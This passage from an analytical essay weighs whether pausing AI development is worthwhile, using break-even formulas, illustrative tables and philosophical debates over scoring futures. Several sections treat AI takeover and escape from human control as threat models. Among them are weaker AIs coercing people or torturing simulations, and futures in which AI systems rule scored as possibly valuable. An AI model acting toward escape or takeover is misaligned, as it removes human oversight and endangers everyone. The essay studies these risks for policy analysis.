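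The effect also depends on how AI systems would behave if they took over. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a misaligned AI to be worse than human settlers. But an AI with no interest in minds might create fewer of them than people would, and so cause less suffering and less happiness. If the chance of an s-risk after a takeover were only 2 per cent in the example above, preventing takeovers would slightly raise the total chance of an s-risk. Someone who cared only about suffering would then have little reason to support a slowdown to preserve human control, while someone who also valued happiness still could.

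Less capable AI systems might cause more suffering than very capable ones if they escaped control. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour and could defeat its rivals quickly. A weaker AI might force people to work for it, rule by terror because it could not secure obedience in other ways, or fight long wars. It might also experiment on simulated people because it could not predict human behaviour more efficiently. A slowdown would therefore be dangerous if it kept the world for years with systems just strong enough to take over. Starting it earlier, while people could still switch every system off, would avoid this danger. The argument also depends on the AI staying weak, since an AI confined to one planet cannot cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and one that spreads across galaxies will probably have become much more capable on the way.

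## How the decision changes when the values change

People who disagree widely about AI control, posthuman futures and suffering can still agree about a particular delay, because it may be worthwhile under all of their scores. That depends on how much the delay improves the odds of a good outcome and how much value it sacrifices. A short formula relates these quantities on the scale that sets extinction at 0 and flourishing at 1.

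### The break-even rule

Suppose a delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, which moves a probability Δ from an AI-controlled future to a flourishing one. If the AI-controlled future scores *a*, the gain is Δ(1 − *a*). The delay also has costs, *c*. And it has a chance π of becoming a permanent ban, so that a world without superintelligence, which scores *n*, takes the place of a flourishing future. The delay is worthwhile if

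Δ(1 − *a*) > *c* + π(1 − *n*).

On the left, Δ depends on how well safety research works, and 1 − *a* is how much worse it is for AI systems to rule than for humanity to flourish. The cost *c* covers the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, the later start of a good future, and any added risk of nuclear war or pandemics. Each of these has to be measured as a share of the difference in value between extinction and flourishing, so the weight given to deaths depends on how many future lives are counted. A year's deaths are about 0.7 per cent of everyone alive, but less than a millionth of the lives at stake if 10¹⁴ people are still to come. In the last term, π is a political forecast and 1 − *n* is what humanity would miss by never building superintelligence.

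Dividing the right-hand side by 1 − *a* gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest Δ that makes the delay worthwhile. The numbers below are illustrative and all use *c* = 0.004.

| Score for AI control (*a*) | Score for no superintelligence (*n*) | Chance of a permanent ban (π) | Break-even risk reduction | Is a cut of 3 points enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 5% | 2.4 points | Yes |
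| 0.4 | 0.7 | 5% | 3.2 points | No |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5% | 3.6 points | No |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1% | 1.5 points | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 5% | 19 points | No |

A modest change in either score can reverse the decision in the first row. But lowering the chance of a permanent ban from 5 to 1 per cent more than offsets both changes combined. If AI control scores 1 or more, no reduction in its probability can justify a delay.

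### When extinction and suffering also change

A delay may shift the odds of other outcomes too. The table shows how two delays change the probabilities, again with illustrative numbers.

| Outcome | Value | Delay without added suffering | Delay with added suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | +4 points | +3.5 points |
| AI control | *a* | −3 points | −3 points |
| Extinction | 0 | −1 point | −1 point |
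| Large-scale suffering | *s* | no change | +0.5 points |

Without added suffering, the gain is 0.04 − 0.03*a*. It is negative only if *a* is above 4/3, so someone would reject this delay only if they thought an AI-controlled future was more than a third better than flourishing. In the earlier three-outcome example, the threshold for *a* was two thirds, because that delay made extinction more likely. People can therefore disagree much more about the value of AI successors and still favor a pause if it lowers the risk of extinction as well as takeover.

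Including suffering changes the gain from delay to 0.035 − 0.03*a* + 0.005*s*. If AI control is worth nothing (*a* = 0), the gain becomes negative when *s* is below −7, which means suffering is more than seven times as bad as flourishing is good. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally, and so scores a future of universal agony at −1, should still want the delay, with a gain of 0.03, but someone who gives suffering ten times the weight should reject it, with a loss of 0.015.

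The two value judgements interact. If AI control scores 0.7, the delay stops being worthwhile at an *s* of −2.8, because preventing a takeover then gains less to offset the suffering. If AI control scores −1, which is worse than extinction, *s* would have to fall below −13 before the delay stopped being worthwhile.

The half-point increase in the risk of suffering is a guess, and the delay could lower the risk instead. If it lowered the risk by half a point, giving suffering more weight would strengthen the case for delay. People who give suffering great weight therefore have the most reason to find out whether a given pause would raise or lower this risk.

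### How much risk a year is worth

People often state the trade-off as how much a year's delay would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. Their figures differ by a factor of several million.

| What the figure weighs | Cut in risk worth one year's delay |
|---|---|
| Lost time against a billion-year future ("Astronomical Waste") | 0.0000001 points |
| Deaths during the delay against the whole future | 0.002 points |
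| The same, plus the danger of a crisis during the delay | 0.1 points |
| Deaths during the delay against the lives of people now alive | 0.7 points |

The 0.7 figure is the percentage of the world's population that dies each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, a person who counts only people now alive should require each year of delay to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points. If a takeover would kill only half of humanity and leave the rest no worse off, the required cut doubles.

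The figures of 0.002 and 0.1 come from one participant in an online debate about slowing AI. A rate of 0.002 is 1/350 of 0.7, which implies that a catastrophe is 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. This values the future at nearly three trillion lives, which is modest by longtermist standards. With 10¹⁴ future lives, a cut of only about 0.00006 points would offset the deaths during the delay. The figure from "Astronomical Waste" is lower still because it leaves out present deaths and counts only the small part of the future that humanity misses by starting late.

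The 50-fold increase from 0.002 to 0.1 reflects a forecast, not a difference in values. The participant imagined that the US government was already acting strongly to make AI safe, and estimated a chance of around 1 per cent a year that a shock would leave less careful actors in control of AI. If such a shock raised the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, each year of waiting would add 0.1 percentage points to that risk.

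Participants also disagreed about how ordinary people would make this trade-off. One guessed that the common-sense figure was closer to 1 percentage point a year than to 0.1, since societies spend far more on medicine than on preventing existential catastrophes. The first participant replied that people mind the deaths of the young much more than those of the old. Americans in their thirties die at a rate of about 0.25 per cent a year, and halving that to allow for extra concern about children gives roughly 0.1. Someone else thought that no government would knowingly accept a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and suggested 0.01 per cent. Accepting an added risk to get AI a year sooner has the same expected value as refusing a year's delay that would remove the same risk, but people who favour the status quo may accept one and not the other.

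These differences change the decision for some pauses but not for others. A five-year pause that halved a 20 per cent risk would remove 2 percentage points of risk a year, enough to justify the pause on every figure in the table. Barnett's example, a ten-year pause that halves a 2 per cent risk, removes 0.1 points a year. That is 50 times the reduction needed by someone whose threshold is 0.002 points a year, but only a seventh of what someone who counts only people now alive would need.

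The first participant thought a well-timed pause of about five years could easily halve the risk. The participant who placed common sense near 1 point doubted that any delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, and suspected that this was their main disagreement.

### A calculation in dollars

A supporter of a long pause has claimed that no reasonable choice of numbers could count against pausing. He compares superintelligence in 2034, with a 50 per cent chance of going well, to superintelligence in 2100, with a 70 per cent chance. He assumes that a future without superintelligence is worth $0, that success is worth $10²⁶ (about the combined yearly output of a trillion Earths), and that failure costs $10¹⁸ (a trillion future lives at a million dollars each). He subtracts $10²⁴ from the value of success in 2100 to account for the 66 extra years of avoidable death and misery.

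Building in 2034: 0.5 × 10²⁶ − 0.5 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵

Building in 2100: 0.7 × (10²⁶ − 10²⁴) − 0.3 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵

The large dollar amounts make little difference to the decision. Dividing them all by 10²⁶ gives the familiar scale, with success at 1 and failure very close to 0. Waiting then raises expected value from 0.50 to 0.69, almost entirely because the calculation assumes that waiting raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. A rise from 50 to 51 per cent would have been enough to favour delay.

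A commenter objected to two of the values, arguing that a world without superintelligence could also lose everything, because civilisation might collapse for good if it never got beyond human intelligence, and that a universe full of AI systems with alien goals need not be worthless. The commenter suggested scores of 0 for a dead universe, 100 to 1,100 for one filled with such AI systems, 1,000 to 1,100 for a glorious posthuman one, and −10,000 for one full of suffering. On these scores, AI control is worth between about 0.1 and 1.1 times as much as the posthuman future, and the commenter thought that opposing a pause looked fairly reasonable.

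A high score for AI successors reverses the result of the calculation by itself only if it is above about 0.95. If the calculation also includes the risk of collapse, a much lower score is enough. The table uses the supporter's probabilities and his 1 per cent penalty for lateness, and gives a collapse a value of 0.

| Score for AI control | Chance of permanent collapse before 2100 that cancels the gain |
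|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1% |

The supporter replied that he expected the world to keep improving until 2100 without superintelligence, and doubted that a different assumption would change the result. But if AI control scores 0.5, a risk of collapse of less than 0.2 per cent a year is enough to change it. He did agree that anyone who considers the AI successors a good outcome can use his formula to conclude that people should rush.

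He also wrote that counting futures of extreme suffering would strengthen the case for a pause further. Such a future scores about −10 on the commenter's scale, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points in its probability cancels a rise of one percentage point in the probability of a flourishing future. Counting these futures therefore favours a 66-year pause if the pause makes them less likely, and weighs heavily against it if the pause makes them more likely.

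### Waiting in a dangerous world

A simple model shows how long humanity should wait when both waiting and launching are dangerous. Suppose that some other catastrophe ends humanity with probability *b* each year, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would remove this danger. Let *D* be the current risk that a launch fails, and *r* the yearly rate at which research reduces it. Another year of waiting removes about *r* × *D* of launch risk. It also adds a danger *b*, which only matters if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

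*r* × *D* = *b* × (1 − *D*), and so *D* = *b*/(*b* + *r*).

This threshold has nearly the same form as Bostrom's launch threshold for people now alive, but it uses the yearly risk of extinction instead of the yearly risk that a person dies. If research cuts the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent gives a threshold of 19 per cent, while an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent gives 1 per cent. In these models, choosing between person-affecting and impersonal values therefore amounts to choosing which yearly risk to count.

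If a failed launch leads to an AI-controlled future worth *a*, the loss from failure shrinks and the threshold rises to *b*/[(*b* + *r*)(1 − *a*)]. The waiting times below assume an initial launch risk of 20 per cent.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Yearly risk from other causes | AI control scores 0 | AI control scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | Launch at 1%, after 30 years | Launch at 2%, after 23 years |
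| 10% | 1% | Launch at 9%, after 8 years | Launch at 18%, after 1 year |
| 1% | 0.1% | Launch at 9%, after 79 years | Launch at 18%, after 10 years |
| 1% | 1% | Launch now | Launch now |

A tenfold change in either of the factual inputs usually changes the threshold several-fold, while raising the score for AI control from 0 to 0.5 only doubles it. But the less research achieves each year, the more the length of a pause depends on values. When research is slow, doubling the threshold from 9 to 18 per cent can shorten the wait from 79 years to 10, because lowering the risk from 18 per cent to 9 takes decades.

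The same formula explains why governments might launch too early. A government may put its yearly risk of being destroyed in a nuclear war at 1 per cent, even if humanity's yearly risk is only 0.1 per cent. If research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, that government would launch once the risk fell to 9 per cent, although humanity should wait until it falls to 1 per cent. Publishing a safety technique that cut the launch risk from 15 to 5 per cent could therefore do harm if it led such a government to launch at once, when others would otherwise have persuaded it to wait.

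### What a month's pause buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning month by month. His model covers the period from the arrival of AI that fully automates software engineering to the arrival of AI that beats top human experts at practically every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Both numbers are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

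AI is dangerous in this model for two reasons. Existing systems may escape control for as long as they run, and each step to a stronger system brings new dangers. A pause stops the steps, but the existing systems go on running. Safety research reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so the reduction in total danger from a month's pause is

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the growth of safety knowledge in that month, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the month's danger from existing systems. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total of monthly risk. A total of *H* corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so 75 per cent is a total of about 1.39.

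At the start of the period, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.39 and *w* is only 0.002. A month's pause then saves 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. Later pauses save less, because the systems already running are more dangerous and less danger lies ahead. After month 15.9, a pause adds more risk than it removes. If the laboratory moves its idle research computers to safety work, a month's pause at the start saves 0.255. If it uses them all to serve customers, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed, and by month 14.8 pauses no longer reduce risk overall.

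These results assume that pauses work, so they are not evidence that pauses do. Gan set the speed of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 per cent for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed that this policy was equivalent to a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the formula is more useful for finding out how much the results depend on that number.

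The table applies it to a one-month pause at the start and counts only people now alive. If superintelligence would have prevented every death, about 0.06 per cent of them would die because of the pause. The last column shows the highest value AI control could have for people now alive with the pause still worthwhile.

| Risk at full speed | Later danger removed by a month of research | Risk removed by the pause | Highest score for AI control |
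|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 2.9 points | 0.98 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.8 points | 0.93 |
| 75% | 0.9% | 0.24 points | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.07 points | 0.11 |

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, almost everyone should want the pause, even people who think the starting risk is only 10 per cent and that AI rule would be quite good. If research is a tenth as productive and the starting risk is 10 per cent, someone who scores AI rule at only 0.2 should reject the pause. If research is less than about a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes, even a pause at the start would increase the risk.

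Gan also asks whether a government could promise both to cap the monthly danger and to limit the delay. In his scenario, the cap is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late. Without safety research, the final system's danger would be 57 times the cap, so it has to be halved nearly six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even with every computer working on safety, so the government needs at least about 17 months and has 30. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

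A simple policy works when productivity is 0.69 times the assumed level. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power will have quadrupled by then, so the original path will need only an eighth of the laboratory's computers instead of half. The policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. Gan does not convert risk into lost services, but that exchange would be acceptable under almost any set of values if the inputs are right.

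The model also tests Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. With Gan's basic assumptions, a 12-month pause does the most good at the start. Pausing at month 9 is better if stronger systems make safety research up to three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. Even then, the late pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points and the early one by 45, so timing matters much less than pausing at all.

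### Agreements that run out

The Risk Ceilings model leaves out rivals, who may not slow down when the leader does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country six months behind the leader. Some limits on the leader's companies then lower the leader's own risk but raise the worldwide risk, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the rival catch up when systems are most dangerous. For these limits, Δ in the break-even rule is negative, so no score for AI control below 1 can make them worthwhile.

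An agreement that both countries keep avoids this problem, but not indefinitely. The follower gets about four fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. That gives the leader time to notice a secret project and respond. But both countries keep adding computers during the pause. After 24 months, a cheating follower could catch up in less than six months, and deterring it would then require closer inspection.

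In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 19, and inspections then cost more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. If both countries commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last until month 25.5, and halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 32. Doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on invented national payoffs, and the two countries may race even when an agreement would benefit both.

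The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is much longer than the agreement lasts in any of these examples, so the plan would need cheaper inspections, faster responses or stronger commitments to safety research. If the pause collapsed after 19 months, it would probably achieve less than the Δ its supporters expected, and might set off a race between two countries that had both added computers in the meantime.

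### Pauses that never end

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, worries about the opposite failure. This pseudonymous writer argues that two forces drive AI forward: chips improve steadily over decades, and investors supply ever more money in the short run. A pause would frighten investors, and their enthusiasm would be hard to revive, so it would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence is worse than even a moderate existential risk.

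That comparison depends on *n*, the score for a world without superintelligence. If building superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction and otherwise leads to flourishing, it scores 0.8, and wolajacy is right only if *n* is below 0.8. Bostrom's figures for people now alive give an *n* of 0.03 if every year counts equally (40 years out of 1,400), but about 0.55 with a 3 per cent discount rate. A participant in the debate about exchange rates guessed that ordinary people would postpone AI indefinitely if its expected death toll were more than 5 to 20 per cent of humanity, which implies an *n* of roughly 0.8 to 0.95.

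The break-even rule charged π(1 − *n*) for the danger of a permanent ban, as if humanity would otherwise be sure to flourish. The real alternative is the gamble of building superintelligence without a delay. Let *V* be the expected value of that gamble and *G* the net gain from a pause that ends as planned. The pause is then worthwhile if

(1 − π)(*V* + *G*) + π × *n* > *V*.

The table sets *V* at 0.54, the value of going ahead in the earlier three-outcome example when AI control scores 0.1.

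| Score for no superintelligence (*n*) | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent ban if the pause gains 0.02 | Highest acceptable chance if the pause gains 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 83% |
| 0.6 | any | any |

Someone who scores a world without superintelligence at 0.6 should prefer even a ban that is certain to be permanent to going ahead at these odds. Someone who scores it at 0.03 can still support a pause that greatly improves safety, but should reject a pause that improves safety only slightly unless the pause is very likely to end.

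Many people who want to stop AI development agree with wolajacy that a permanent ban would be a great loss. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and his co-author Nate Soares would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. But he denies that the choice is now or never. He expects a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone, which puts *V* close to 0, so even a poor world without superintelligence would be better than going ahead. He and wolajacy therefore disagree mainly about the odds of success today and the odds that a pause ends.

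wolajacy's argument for a high π has a weak point. Chips would go on improving during an AI winter, which makes AI steadily cheaper to build, and a later generation of investors could return to it. This describes a delay of decades, not a permanent ban. Short stops evidently can end, since OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, although that says little about a worldwide pause lasting years. A winter of 30 years would still be a disaster on a person-affecting view, because roughly two billion people could die before superintelligence arrived. On the assumptions of "Astronomical Waste", it would cost about three hundred-millionths of the value of the future.

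## Objections to scoring futures, and ways to decide without a single score

A permanent ban could be a disaster or a relief, depending partly on whether a world without superintelligence scores 0.03 or 0.6, and nobody has a reliable way to find out. Some critics conclude that people should stop scoring futures. A few of their objections justify only wider ranges of scores, while others would rule out any comparison of a pause's long-run effects.

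### The price of extinction

In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compare how serious different scenarios in which people lose control of AI would be. From 130 works they identified 40 scenarios, and they kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, which the researchers price at $543.5 trillion. They averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the grounds that extinction would wipe out all of it, with a figure of $600 trillion. The American judge Richard Posner calculated the second figure in 2004 by valuing a life at $50,000.

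Neither method captures what most people think is bad about extinction. Total wealth includes houses, firms and savings but not the people who own them. Posner values a life at $50,000, a figure he adjusted for the tiny probability of disaster. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop particle-accelerator experiments, objects that a life is worth the same however likely its loss is. It takes $5 million, a hundred times Posner's figure, as a standard value from economists' work and recalculates the price.

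The last column below gives the cut in extinction risk that would justify a pause costing $10 trillion in lost output. The $10 trillion is an invented figure.

| What the price covers | Price of extinction | Cut in risk worth $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| World wealth | $487 trillion | 2.1 points |
| Lives at $50,000 each (Posner) | $600 trillion | 1.7 points |
| Six billion lives at $5 million each | $30,000 trillion | 0.03 points |
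| Six billion people for a billion years, at $129,000 per year of life | $774 billion trillion | about a billionth of a point |

The last price uses the article's formula and assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. At $129,000 per person, one year of life for six billion people is worth $774 trillion, which is more than the Playbook's price for losing everyone forever.

Stix and colleagues call economic damage an imperfect proxy and suggest that later work could measure health or well-being instead. They needed the price only to place scenarios on a logarithmic chart, where a second Great Depression ($16.7 trillion) scores 90 and extinction scores 100. The price is good enough for sorting scenarios by seriousness, but using it in a cost-benefit analysis of a pause would give a badly misleading answer. Probabilities can also mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*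 (2026) warns that a precise-looking chance of extinction can hide disagreements about the time horizon, the safeguards in place and what counts as extinction. It adds that multiplying probability by loss does not determine what either number should be.

The best reply is that a government sets a price on extinction even when it refuses to name one. If it turns down a $10 trillion pause that would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it has treated extinction as costing less than $1,000 trillion. Writing down a rough price at least makes that judgement visible. It also shows when a more precise price is unnecessary, since all four prices would justify a $10 trillion pause that cut the risk by three points.

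### Futures that resist ranking

Some futures may have no exact score. Suppose someone cannot decide between a comfortable life of 1,000 years under AI rule and an ordinary lifespan in a world that people govern themselves. If the two were equally good, adding one year to the long life would make it the better choice. But most people who could not decide before still could not. So the two futures were not equally good, and neither was better.

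The philosophers Ruth Chang and John Broome explain such cases differently. Chang thinks two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Broome thinks it is vague which is better, much as it can be vague whether a man with a little hair is bald. On either account, giving each option a single score misrepresents the choice, because one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another.

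The losses in a global catastrophe are varied enough to make this plausible. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* asks how to value the rest of the biosphere relative to the human population, and how to value the historical record. It attempts a figure only for future generations, and counting their loss makes the destruction of the Earth ten million times as bad as the immediate deaths. It notes that one can still ask for whom the loss of those future lives would be bad.

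Defenders of scores reply that people with incomplete rankings can be led into losses. Someone who has the 1,001-year life might swap it for self-government, since neither is better, and then swap self-government for the 1,000-year life for the same reason. They have lost a year without making a choice that looked wrong. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) answers that the argument assumes people must judge each choice without regard to their earlier ones. Someone who remembers giving up 1,001 years can refuse 1,000. That seems right for individuals, but governments change hands and lose track of earlier choices, so a series of ministers with incomplete rankings might well trade away an agreement on AI in this way.

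### Tiny chances of enormous value

When decisions are made by expected value, one very unlikely possibility can settle them, a result philosophers call fanatical. Suppose a pause would certainly save all eight billion people alive, but going ahead at once has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to 10³⁰ extra happy lives. That chance is worth 10¹⁸ lives in expectation. If the lives of the eight billion and their descendants add up to less than that, going ahead is better on the total view, even though everyone would almost certainly die.

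Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (2021) how hard these verdicts are to avoid. They start with a good outcome that is certain and exchange it, step by step, for slightly less likely but far better ones. If each step makes the prize ten times as large and its probability 1 per cent smaller, the chance of winning is about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 steps and 1 in 540 million after 2,000. There are three possible responses: accept every step and end up fanatical; stop, and hold that from some point on no prize is large enough to make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it; or deny that the last gamble must be better than the first if each is better than the one before.

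Hayden Wilkinson argues in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) that it is better to accept the fanatical verdicts. He thinks people who reject them have to let their choices depend on remote events that those choices cannot affect. Mogensen shows how this happens if there is an upper limit on how much any outcome can count. Standard decision theory gives some support to such a limit. For example, a game might pay 2 with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of one quarter, 8 with a probability of one eighth, and so on without end. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so someone without a limit would prefer the game to any prize it could pay.

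A natural way to set limits is an S-shaped curve that flattens out for extremely good and extremely bad worlds. The figures below come from one such curve. The safe option adds 1 unit of value to the universe, while the gamble has an even chance of adding 0 or 2.

| Value of the rest of the universe | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| −3 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

People should take the safe option if the rest of the universe is neutral, and the gamble if it is full of suffering. So the decision about a risky AI launch could depend on whether distant aliens are happy. Mogensen notes that the curve may be almost straight over the range that humans can affect. The aliens' welfare would then hardly affect the decision, but the limit would also do little to reduce the weight given to vast human populations.

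Rules that give bad outcomes extra weight can similarly depend on uncertainty about welfare elsewhere in the universe. Take the risk-weighted rule from Pettigrew's argument for extinction, with *k* = 2, and a choice between adding 2 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of adding 1 or 4. The rule values the gamble at 1.75, so it favours the certain gain. But suppose the rest of the universe contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The certain gain then scores 5.40 and the gamble 5.57, because adding 2 units no longer guarantees a particular total. Mogensen finds that with enough uncertainty of this kind, the rule favours human survival in Pettigrew's example even when *k* = 21.

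David Thorstad questions the size of the prize instead. In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), he argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should not also expect it to have an enormous future. If each century is worth *v* and carries a risk *r* of extinction, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect the value of four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, or *v*/*r* in general, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century. The gain is exactly *v*, one century of human life, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 1 per cent, because later dangers will probably end humanity anyway.

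The usual answer is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, removing this century's risk is worth 2,000 centuries. This answer needs a reason to expect the risk to fall that far and stay low. Some people think superintelligence would provide the protection, which would require that it can be made safe and that the people who control it never fight one another. If the later risk stayed at 1 per cent per century, a pause that cut extinction risk by one percentage point would gain about one century of value, instead of the ten million years in "Astronomical Waste".

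### Not knowing which way the effects point

Any estimate of expected value needs at least a view about whether an action does more good than harm. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman argued that people hardly ever have such a view. Holding up a car for ten seconds can change which child its driver later conceives, and that child's descendants may include benefactors and tyrants. Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that such effects are no more likely to be bad than good, so they cancel out in expectation. She found it harder to dismiss cases with specific reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. A pause in AI development is such a case, since it could make AI safer or pass the lead to a less careful country.

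DiGiovanni goes further, with an argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one action for the good of everyone, people need grounds to think that a fully informed version of themselves would expect it to do better.
2. If they understand the possible consequences too coarsely, they have no such grounds.
3. Their understanding of any action's effects on the whole universe is that coarse.

Concern for everyone's good would then give no reason to favour or oppose a pause. The problem is worse than ordinary uncertainty, because people cannot list many of the outcomes that matter. A phrase such as "misaligned AI takes over" covers many different worlds. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni therefore replaces a single expected value with a range of values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the missing detail. One action is better than another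 only if it has a higher expected value under every one of these ways. He thinks AI safety work does not meet this standard.

He thinks it does not help to assume that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out. Each newly discovered consequence changes what people should expect from those still undiscovered, so an exact balance would be a coincidence. He says the practical reply that people who act on their best guesses do better than people who suspend judgement begs the question, because "better" already assumes a way of adding up the consequences. *The Learning Trap* describes this part of the debate as stalled at an exchange of intuitions.

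*The Train to Arbitraryland* offers a more promising reply, that nobody knows where the line falls between understanding that is good enough and understanding that is not. DiGiovanni places it where the result starts to depend on arbitrary choices about the details. He thinks everyday decisions fall on the safe side because people understand how the effects come about and have often succeeded before. With attempts to improve the far future, later discoveries have repeatedly shown apparent benefits to be harms. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. A vaccination programme also changes who will live in a thousand years, and its supporters do not suspend judgement. If they may set aside effects they cannot foresee, supporters of a pause may ask to do the same.

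However, setting those effects aside would by default give most of the influence to Bostrom's person-affecting calculation, because the remaining effects are mostly on people alive now. DiGiovanni also points out that people have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, even if they are clueless about the total.

### Theories without a common unit

Someone unsure whether future people count might average the values that different moral theories assign to each option, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be right. This requires putting the theories' values on a common scale. Suppose a pause would lead to ten million more deaths among people alive now but save a trillion future lives in expectation. If the theories use the same unit, even a 1 per cent credence in the total view, which counts future lives as well as present ones, is enough to favour the pause. If each theory's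 best option is instead scored 1 and its worst 0, the choice follows the more probable theory.

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose giving the theories equal influence by rescaling their scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance across the available options. The table applies this to someone with 60 per cent confidence that only people now alive count and 40 per cent confidence in the total view. The scores are invented and already have equal variance.

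| Option | Only people now alive count | Total view | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Five-year pause | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Century-long pause | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The five-year pause wins easily. But if the century-long pause is removed, going ahead wins by 60 to 40. With only two options left, rescaling makes the difference of 0.1 in the first column count as much as the difference of 1 in the second. Mogensen points out that with two options, the stakes can't be higher under one theory than another. Whether a pause is right can therefore depend on an option that nobody would choose.

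Using the same scale for every decision would avoid this, but it can let one theory dominate another. Suppose everyone has a welfare of 5 and a new person would have 8. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 3, the new life adds 5 whatever the population size. On the average view, it adds about 0.03 in a population of 100 and less than a billionth in a population of ten billion. In a large enough population, the critical-level view therefore determines the choice almost regardless of how unlikely that view is to be correct.

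Theories that share a unit are easier to combine. For example, a person with 70 per cent confidence in the total view and 30 per cent in a critical level of 10 should act as if the critical level were 3. Mogensen notices that such averaging tends to make human survival look less valuable than it does on the total view, even to someone who is nearly sure the total view is right. This is because the other plausible theories tend to lower the value of the future. Some set a positive threshold for a life to count as an improvement, but he knows of no plausible theory that values each life separately and sets a negative one. Similarly, some treat inequality as bad, but none treats it as good.

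Attitudes to risk follow the same pattern if caution might be morally required, since hardly anyone thinks recklessness is required. But Mogensen argues that if caution is merely allowed, people should ignore it. Extra caution is then acceptable only if the theory that allows it is correct, while maximising expected value is acceptable either way.

### Risk without consent

A high expected total may not entitle anyone to risk other people's lives. In "Full speed ahead!", Häggström proposes that nobody build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. But if 60 per cent agreed, 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they had refused or never considered.

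In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" of age and disease. Most people who would die during a pause have not agreed to that either.

Both policies have victims, but the victims may have different complaints. A woman who dies of cancer during a pause dies of a disease nobody gave her, while an AI catastrophe would kill her through something other people built. Most people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The distinction weakens if a cure for her cancer already exists and the pause keeps it from her.

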